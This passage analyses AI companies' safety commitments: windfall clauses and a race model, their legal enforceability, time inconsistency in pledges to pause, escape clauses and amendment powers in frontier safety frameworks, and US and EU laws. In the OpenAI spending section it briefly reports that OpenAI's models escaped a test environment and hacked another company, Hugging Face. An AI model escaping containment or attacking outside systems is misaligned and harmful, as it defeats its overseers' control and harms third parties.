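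Shareholders would also have little time to object. Delaware courts would normally expect a challenge within about three years of the signing, and a later payment under the same contract would not restart the clock. To block the payments, a court would have to take away the contractual rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong. "The Windfall Clause" considers such a challenge very unlikely to succeed, though it acknowledges that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

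This defence weakens as a company's prospects improve, because its directors can no longer describe the expected cost as small. That is one reason to sign early, before anyone knows who will win. Signing early also has commercial advantages. The company gains goodwill from employees and the public immediately, while any large payments come much later. Once it expects a windfall, its shareholders have far more to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues also thought that people would negotiate better terms while nobody was yet immensely rich, and doubted that governments could easily introduce a tax after the windfall, when the company would have enormous resources for lobbying.

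### A model of companies competing for the prize

Early signing might also make competition between AI companies safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an earlier mathematical model of an AI race. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

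If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1 and each loser receives 1 − e. The model's enmity parameter, e, measures how much a company minds a rival winning. At 0 the company doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the leader is ahead in capability by a gap of Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and overtake, which is worth about s − Δ. It accepts defeat only if

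(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

It is therefore against the leader's interest to be safer than Δ/e. If the gap Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, its safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

Now suppose that all the companies have promised to give half the prize to good causes, and that they mind this only a little: 0.2 on the scale used for e. The prize is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 to the winner. To a loser it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, because half of it goes to the same causes whoever wins. The runner-up has less to gain by overtaking, and accepts defeat as long as

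0.65s ≥ 0.9(s − 0.2), which simplifies to s ≤ 0.72.

The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Even though the leader gives away half the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to about 0.47.

In the paper's baseline case, two companies that do not yet know their capabilities both gain from pledging the entire prize, as long as their dislike of donating is no more than about 0.4. They become more willing to join as competition becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies are competing or their capabilities are closer together. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In theory, this stops a company from benefiting from a safer race without pledging anything, but in practice one company could block the whole arrangement by refusing to sign.

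Bova and colleagues concluded that companies would rarely wish to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, but their equations imply that the leader often would. A leader far enough ahead can be fully safe without a clause, so it gains nothing from staying and loses part of the prize, as they acknowledge. In the baseline case, with two companies, e at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, a lead that large occurs 56% of the time. Under the half-prize pledge in the example, the leader would prefer no clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.45, which happens about 60% of the time with two companies and about 28% with five. Bova and colleagues reached their more optimistic conclusion by comparing the average terms that companies would accept before and after learning their positions, not by counting the leaders that would rather leave.

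The leaders who want to withdraw are those furthest ahead, and a company that earns a historic windfall may well be one of them. The model therefore supports the clause more strongly as a way to make a close race safer than as a way to share a runaway winner's profits.

It also assumes that the winner pays. The payment is due only after the race, when the winner has already benefited from the race being safer. In the example, the winner keeps 0.9 if it pays and 1 if it doesn't. Bova and colleagues recognised that a rich winner might break its promise. They argued that the gains from a clause give companies a strong reason to find a credible way to commit beforehand, but they did not model one.

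The results also depend on who controls the donations. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that a clause would mainly benefit companies' managers, leaving them with more wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would. A manager who expects to direct a large charitable fund might race harder to win it. An independent distributor would reduce this danger, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving companies some influence over the spending to make them more willing to sign.

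### Whether a court could make the company pay

If spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on lawyers and lobbyists freed a company with profits of $6 trillion from a $971 billion bill, the company could still save money. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered cruder methods, such as bribing or threatening judges. As safeguards, they suggested choosing courts with broad jurisdiction, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. They accepted that no contract can guarantee that the rule of law will survive such a concentration of wealth.

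*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that the clause could fail even in an honest court. The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages. If a company breaks the agreement before any windfall arrives, the court has to estimate the distributor's loss, and it ignores possibilities it regards as remote speculation. A judge might well regard the claim that one company will soon earn 1% of world output as that kind of speculation until it comes true.

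The other main remedy is specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. An English court can refuse it if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, if the court thinks damages are adequate, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent third party.

With remedies this weak, breaking the promise may cost a company less than keeping it. Suppose the company owes $70.8 billion and sees a 50% chance that a court will eventually make it pay. Its expected payment after a breach is $35.4 billion, so it gains by refusing to pay unless the legal costs and the damage to its reputation exceed the $35.4 billion it expects to save.

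Enforcement should be much more likely once the profits are in the company's accounts, because the distributor can then claim a definite sum. The law student accepts that remoteness would not be a problem at that stage. A company is more likely to escape the clause earlier, by moving the technology out of reach before there is a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this would be bad business. The clause would apply to the proceeds of a sale, so shareholders would lose out unless the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller.

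This reply works only if the price reflects the technology's real prospects. In the analysis's example, a major shareholder privately believes one part of the company has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder pushes the company to sell that part to a firm with no windfall clause in exchange for shares in the buyer, which the company then distributes to its own shareholders. The shareholders keep their stake in any windfall, while the company reports only a modest gain. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove the technology was worth vastly more than anyone had paid for it, and that the buyer had acted in bad faith.

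The student proposed several repairs. The contract could let a panel of experts set any damages, though the company would have an incentive to insist on experts who are sceptical about AI. The contract could also state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, though a court might strike this out as a penalty. The distributor should give something in return for the promise, so that specific performance is at least available. A promise of shares might also be easier to enforce than one of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and more readily order a company to hand them over. The student doubted that all these measures together would stop a determined, well-advised company from escaping its promise.

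O'Keefe and colleagues were more confident about US law, under which courts have traditionally favoured charitable promises and can enforce them even when the recipient gives nothing in return. This makes the promise binding, but a company could still sell the technology early. A companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, concluded that Delaware and English law are similar, but several differences could make a clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom.

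### From a share of profits to shares in the company

No court has had the chance to settle these disputes. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. More than a decade later, no major AI company is publicly known to have signed a clause. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) gave a 1% chance that one would do so by 2025, and the question resolved as "No". The closest real example was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which O'Keefe and colleagues treated as a possible variant.

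The main proposals of 2026 involve handing over shares now instead of profits later. In October, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) also covered Elon Musk's promise to give one share of SpaceX to every child in America the following year. Neither promise depends on extreme profits, so outsiders can soon see whether the shares have changed hands.

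Giving away shares also costs the existing owners much more up front than signing a windfall clause. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 5% of Anthropic is worth $50 billion. Under the assumptions used above, with a 10% discount rate, signing the clause would cost that much only if the company had about a 17% chance of earning $1.5 trillion a year. Transferring the shares would therefore be better evidence of intent than signing a clause that the company expected never to apply.

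However, shares could raise less money than the clause. A 5% stake is a claim to roughly 5% of profits, however large they are, whereas the clause takes a larger proportion as profits rise. Ignoring taxes and any new shares the company issues, the two would raise the same amount at annual profits of about $1.5 trillion. At $6 trillion, the stake would be worth $300 billion a year, less than a third of what the clause would raise. Shareholders also receive cash only when the company pays dividends or they sell their shares.

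The recipient matters as much as the amount. Anthropic's fund is an entity within the company. Pollard and Grantham-Philips reported that AI companies had not yet decided how transparent their plans would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. If a company hands over shares, nobody has to collect a huge debt from it after a windfall, but the company still controls the money if it controls the fund.

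Other proposals would give the shares to the government. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in April 2026. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that by July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to a US fund.

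Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed making the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. The *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes a one-off tax of 50% of the equity of any AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI-related receipts, payable within 90 days.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* warns that both the Sanders tax and the voluntary government stakes that President Trump is exploring could skew the government's incentives, because a government with a large stake in AI companies would profit from their growth while regulating them. Both plans would direct the gains to Americans, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a windfall to benefit people everywhere.

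## Testing whether the promise would still be kept at the trigger

A company can benefit from signing a windfall clause now, when the expected cost is about $3 billion, and from refusing to pay later, when the clause requires $70.8 billion a year. This can happen even if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone. An evaluator therefore has to compare what the company would lose by keeping the promise with what it would lose by breaking it on the day the trigger occurs.

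The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his hostage but fears that the hostage will go to the police. The hostage would gladly promise to stay silent, but will have no reason to keep that promise once free. The kidnapper can't rely on it, so both are worse off. Schelling's solution was for the hostage to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. Similarly, Schelling argued that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court.

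Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave time inconsistency its standard form in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are built, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The government means well throughout and makes the best decision available at each point, yet the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

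An AI company's executives can be in the same position. They may fully intend to pause, but once they have a dangerous model, thousands of employees to pay and a rival close behind, they may conclude just as sincerely that they should carry on.

### Why both kinds of company sign

Suppose two companies are considering a promise to halt development at a dangerous threshold. The sincere company intends to keep the promise, and the opportunist plans to break it. Signing earns either company $3 billion in goodwill from staff, customers and regulators. The trigger has a 5% chance of occurring. If it does, keeping the promise costs $40 billion in lost sales and competitive position, while breaking it carries a 50% chance of a $10 billion penalty, or $5 billion on average.

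| | Sincere company | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill from signing | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected cost at signing | 5% × $40 billion = $2 billion | 5% × $5 billion = $0.25 billion |
| Net gain from signing | $1 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Cost if the trigger occurs | $40 billion | $5 billion |

Both companies sign, and the opportunist gains more from signing. If the trigger occurs, the sincere company can save $35 billion by behaving like the opportunist. To keep its promise, it would have to resist that temptation, quite possibly under different executives and investors.

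The two options would cost the same at the trigger only if half the penalty equaled $40 billion, which means a penalty of $80 billion. California's maximum fine for violating a framework is $1 million, one eighty-thousandth of that. The gap tends to widen as a company grows, because a pause loses it more sales while a penalty fixed in dollars stays the same.

The signature becomes less reassuring as the trigger becomes more likely. Once the chance of the trigger passes 7.5%, the sincere company's expected cost exceeds $3 billion, so it no longer gains financially by signing. The opportunist gains until the chance reaches 60%. Between those two figures, a company that cares only about money will sign only if it plans to break the promise. A company that cares about the danger might still sign at a loss, but outsiders can't tell from the signature which kind of company it is.

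### Spending that only a sincere company would want

Safeguards can help to tell them apart. Suppose that $1 billion spent now on security and protection against misuse would shorten a later pause, and cut its cost from $40 billion to $10 billion. For the sincere company, the expected saving is

5% × ($40 billion − $10 billion) = $1.5 billion,

so the work pays for itself. The opportunist would never have paused, so it saves nothing and wastes $1 billion. If the trigger's chance rises to 20%, the sincere company's expected saving rises to $6 billion and the opportunist's is still zero. A company that means to keep its promise should therefore spend more as its models approach the threshold.

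This test fails if observers reward the spending itself. If a well-publicised safety budget brings in another $1 billion of goodwill, the opportunist will fund one too. Even then, the spending can change what happens at the trigger. If the safeguards it pays for reduce the cost of a pause below the $5 billion cost of breaking the promise, the opportunist will pause as well. If a pause still costs $10 billion, the opportunist will break the promise. The size of the budget therefore matters less to an evaluator than how long the company would still have to pause once its preparations were complete.

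The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not it later fights. Or it can tie its hands, for example by making a public vow that voters would punish it for breaking. A pledge to pause is an attempt to tie hands, and in the worked case it fails because the expected punishment is only $5 billion.

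Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They also discussed instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays upfront but can partly recover depending on what it does later. Spending on safeguards that shorten a later pause is close to a reducible cost, because the company recovers the money only if it pauses.

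One of the report's examples of a costly signal of restraint was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. But most outsiders learned of the decision only afterwards, so it could do little to reassure rivals at the time.

Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. This large, recurring expense is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than a statement of principles. However, OpenAI introduced the monitoring after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, so it had strong reasons to prevent a repeat even if it never intended to keep a promise to halt. To learn about a company's intentions from its spending, an evaluator has to subtract what the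 company would have spent anyway.

### The argument that a lone pause makes the world less safe

A company might break its promise for money, but it might also come to believe that keeping the promise would do harm. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this second reason for dropping its pledge to pause. It wrote that if one developer stopped while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

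Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. If one leading company paused, its rivals would carry on.
2. At least one rival is close enough to take the lead during the pause.
3. That rival would take fewer precautions than the company that paused.
4. The paused company would lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence others.
5. The pause would not prompt enough action by governments or other companies to make up for these losses.

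The claim that rivals would carry on has good support. Karnofsky is confident that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Many people inside the industry think that no company can realistically stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a July petition whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, blamed "intense competitive pressure" for this.

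Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because he doubts that every important competitor wants a joint slowdown. If he is right, a promise to pause when others pause may never take effect. The leading companies have since become more open to a joint slowdown. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws to slow frontier AI. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). We can't tell from either proposal what OpenAI would do if Anthropic stopped first.

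Whether a rival could take the lead depends on how long the pause lasts. A company four months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front. Companies have paused or delayed training for short periods. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident and still had its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold in mid-August. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

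Karnofsky was considering a pause that could last years. Anthropic's old policy implied that its most capable future models would need protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. His objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pledge than against a promise to stop for, say, up to three months.

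The claim that the new leader would be less careful is the hardest to check from outside. Anthropic made a weaker version of the argument in June 2026, when it said that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without creating the broader deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). A change of leader makes the world less safe only if the new leader takes more risks. Any company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all use this argument and none will pause.

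Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic improves the whole industry by example. For instance, when job candidates choose it for some responsible practice, competitors become more interested in adopting that practice. He thinks this works better for a leading company, but accepts in a footnote that it still works to some extent for one that isn't leading. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, its history suggests that a company can give up some of its lead without losing its influence. A pause in training new models would also leave the company's researchers free to study existing ones, though perhaps with less money.

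The main disagreement is over how others would react to a pause. GovAI argued that a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the competition that makes pausing difficult. Its researchers did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but went ahead. Karnofsky replies that a company that stopped before it could prove the danger would look deluded, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks that proposals for a joint slowdown are taken more seriously when they come from a company that looks likely to win.

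Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if the careful company stays in front and 6% if a careless rival overtakes it, but 2% if the pause persuades governments to restrain everyone. Let q be the probability that governments respond in this way. The pause reduces the danger only if

2q + 6(1 − q) < 4, which simplifies to q > 0.5.

If the rival is only slightly worse, so that the danger under its leadership is 4.5%, pausing is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.2. Two people who agree on nearly everything else can disagree about pausing because one expects more from governments or thinks the rival is more dangerous.

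### From "a pause could do harm" to "do not promise one"

Even if all five premises are true today, they might not be when the trigger occurs. Karnofsky accepts this. He thinks a lone pause could turn out to be the right choice in several plausible futures, and has written privately about which ones. He opposes promising it in advance because he has very little confidence that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough. Keeping this flexibility leaves the decision to executives at the moment when they would lose the most by stopping. The conclusion of the lone-pause argument is also what is best for their business. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason to want somebody without shares in the company to check the premises.

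Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He helped to invent such policies and led the rewriting of Anthropic's, so his prediction is strong evidence that the original pledges were not credible. GovAI's researchers had also thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, which is partly why they came to view the revision more favourably than they did at first. They judged it better to drop the pledge openly than to keep it and then use an escape clause, which would have encouraged the company to argue that its own models added little risk.

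GovAI had other objections that the argument against pausing alone doesn't answer. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. Such promises would burden Anthropic relatively little and wouldn't give a competitor the lead. GovAI also said that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that the company's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Amodei's November essay is a partial response, since it outlines a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

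Instead of pausing alone, a developer could pause jointly with others. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate precautions. This removes the first premise of the lone-pause argument, provided that the others stop.

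Getting labs to pause together is difficult. Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Competition law also complicates a joint pause. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company that decides on its own to pause raises little concern under US antitrust law because it has made no agreement with a competitor. The legal risk of a joint pause depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

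### How easily each company could release itself

Most companies have worded their promises to account for careless rivals. Some promise to act but include an escape clause, while others promise to act only if their competitors meet certain conditions. In either case, an evaluator can ask whether the company would have to tell anyone that it was no longer bound, what consequences it would face, and whether the obligation would ever return.

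| Wording | When the company is free to proceed | Must it tell anyone? | What does that cost? | Does the obligation return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and other remedies have failed | Employees, board and state authorities | It must admit that its own scaling is unsafe | No rule |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Governments, and the public where possible | It must make a compelling case | No rule |
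| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | It must acknowledge the overall risk | It must invest in lobbying for regulation | No rule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The public | It must stay more protective than the rival | No rule |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no clear lead, and some close rival lacks strong safeguards | Only if it judges industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with rivals | Little | Yes, if conditions change |
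| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No safer project is close to building AGI first | No rule | Nothing | Yes, if such a project appears |

Having to tell people affects the chance of a penalty. In the worked case, a company that broke its promise had a 50% chance of losing $10 billion, an average cost of $5 billion. If an escape clause lets the company present the same decision as permitted, and the chance falls to 10%, the average cost falls to $1 billion. The penalty needed to deter the company then rises from $80 billion to $400 billion.

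METR's wording, by contrast, discourages companies from invoking the clause, because few would want to tell the authorities that their own work is unsafe. Karnofsky now says he would tone down the wording's references to unacceptable and immediate risk, because he no longer expects the danger to be so clear when a company has to decide. That would make the clause more realistic but also easier to invoke.

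A small change in wording made Anthropic's clause much easier to invoke. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, the second version applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor could meet that condition just by being nearly as advanced and somewhat less careful. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers still took the pledge to pause as unconditional. GovAI faulted Anthropic for failing to correct them.

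OpenAI's 2025 clause is the strictest about disclosure. To lower its safeguards, the company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. One problem is that if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. A third company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards too.

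The requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The requirement also becomes easier to satisfy as the rival becomes more dangerous, because OpenAI's contribution looks smaller by comparison. It is unclear what the rival must do to trigger the clause. OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework itself also covers one that only develops it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the safeguards on an unreleased model. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

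Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards that the company could lower if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0, from 2026, starts with weaker obligations and adds stronger ones in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though this duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. Anthropic then promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

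The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want a delay. The promise that applies when Anthropic leads is cancelled if even one competitor is close, and the promise to match the others is cancelled if even one of them is careless. Neither applies in a close race with a single careless competitor, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Karnofsky has described these promises as mainly a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if doing so costs no more than it cost the competitor. This third promise is more likely to apply in practice, but it does not necessarily require a delay.

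If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its rivals would anyway, its risk report must explain the comparison with those rivals and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This disclosure is useful, but Anthropic can redact parts of the report and doesn't have to announce that it no longer believes it has a lead.

The OpenAI Charter's promise is the only one of the six that calls for more restraint when a rival is succeeding. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This promise directly addresses the lone-pause argument, because OpenAI would give way only to a project it considers careful.

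The promise is also a severe case of time inconsistency. OpenAI had no ChatGPT to lose in 2018, but keeping the promise today could mean giving up most of its business to help a competitor. Keeping it would also be hard to undo, since OpenAI could not take back the knowledge it had shared. OpenAI can avoid the promise without announcing anything, just by concluding that the other project is not careful enough or not ahead. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside, although the Charter was still on the company's website in June.

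## Finding out who can change or enforce the promise

If a company can rewrite a promise whenever it likes, it can avoid keeping it even without an escape clause. An evaluator therefore has to find out who can change the text, who could sue the company for breaking the promise, and what a court could order. The answers depend on the promise's legal form.

### Six legal forms, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

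The table gives a simplified picture of US law:

| Form | Who can change it | Who can sue | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Executives | Usually nobody, unless it misled customers or investors | Penalties or compensation for misleading people |
| Board-approved policy | The board | As above; shareholders can also sue directors, but rarely win | As above |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The other party | Damages, and sometimes performance |
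| Corporate charter | The board and a shareholder vote | Shareholders | An order blocking or undoing an act that violates the charter |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The company and the attorney general | The attorney general | Performance, with penalties for contempt if the agreement is part of a court order |
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute names | Whatever the statute provides |

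Breaking a promise made in a blog post or a board policy is usually lawful, though misleading people about the promise may be illegal. A company can sincerely promise to pause, then change its mind years later and announce the change, without deceiving anyone. Laws against deception can apply to a company that never meant to pause, if someone can prove it, but they do little about time inconsistency.

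A contract is harder to escape, but it protects only the people who signed it. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, rewrote their terms on AGI twice in about six months because both wanted to, and nobody else had a say. Damages may also be too small to deter a breach, as the dispute over the windfall clause showed.

Changing a charter takes a shareholder vote, which makes the process slow and public, but the shareholders who vote would lose money from a pause. An attorney general has no such stake. California's attorney general obtained concessions on safety before OpenAI restructured, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). But an attorney general can agree to relax the terms or choose not to enforce them.

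An evaluator has to look at the remedy for breaking a commitment as well as its legal form. No company can repeal a statute by itself, but a contract with a large penalty can restrain a company more than a statute with a small one.

### Who can amend the current frameworks

Anthropic's board approves the company's policy and only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing it. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. Executives can therefore no longer pick a friendly reviewer by themselves. But if a review requested by the trust found a model dangerous, the board could still remove the rule that the model had triggered.

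The trust has more influence over who sits on the board. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the directors, but that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

A company can sometimes avoid a promise without amending the policy. Anthropic puts its Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same officer proposes changes to the policy and helps decide whether a model may go ahead. If the wording is vague, the officer can conclude that a promise doesn't apply.

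Anthropic must publish any new version of the policy, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. It therefore can't weaken the policy secretly, but it can do so without advance notice. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, which is plausible, and the breach was trivial, but the example shows that the company can extend a deadline it has missed.

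Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, proposed changes go through the same process as other safety decisions. OpenAI's leaders can therefore amend the framework without the prior board approval that Anthropic requires, although the board can reverse their decision. Amendments deserve the most suspicion when a model may have reached a critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the August rewrite came after OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model might have reached that threshold for hacking ability.

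Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on councils within Google to approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also reviews how the company implements the framework.

None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to weaken its framework. Even without such consent, a waiting period before any weakening takes effect would help. Anthropic removed its lower threshold for automated research in February 2026. With a six-month wait, the company would have had to judge any model it built before August by the old rule.

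### What the laws add

California was the first US state to turn these frameworks into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A covered developer breaks the law if it violates the framework it wrote.

The company can still change the framework. When it makes a material change, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The change doesn't need the state's approval, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. A company that carries on after reaching a threshold breaks the law, but it might avoid doing so by deleting the threshold first. The 30-day period is looser than Anthropic's own rule, which requires publication by the day the change takes effect.

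An evaluator must also check that the law applies to the document that contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. The better-known Preparedness Framework is a separate document that, according to OpenAI (2026), includes internal practices beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and also addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If a promise to halt appears only in a voluntary document, breaking it does not by itself breach the company's legal duty to follow its SB 53 framework.

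SB 53 offers some protection in that case, because it also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company couldn't legally claim to be keeping a voluntary promise while knowingly breaking it. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't stop a company from admitting that it has changed course.

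New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act closely follows the California model. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show how they comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still satisfy the Act. Signatories promise to implement a safety framework, keep it state-of-the-art, and explain every update. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that judgement and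 can ultimately order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

| Law | Must a company follow its framework? | Can it weaken the framework first? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, if it publishes the change and a justification | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
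| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, if it has signed the code | Only if the framework stays state of the art | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of a delay. Suppose that a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and that holding back a model would cost it 1% of that revenue for as long as the delay lasts. It would lose $500 million a year, or about $1.37 million a day, so California's largest fine for one violation would equal about 18 hours of delay. The largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, which is three years of delay at the same rate. If the delay cost a larger share of revenue, each fine would match a shorter delay:

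| Revenue lost during the delay | Delay that costs as much as a $1 million fine | Delay that costs as much as a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 hours | 3 years |
| 5% | 3.5 hours | 7 months |
| 20% | 53 minutes | 55 days |

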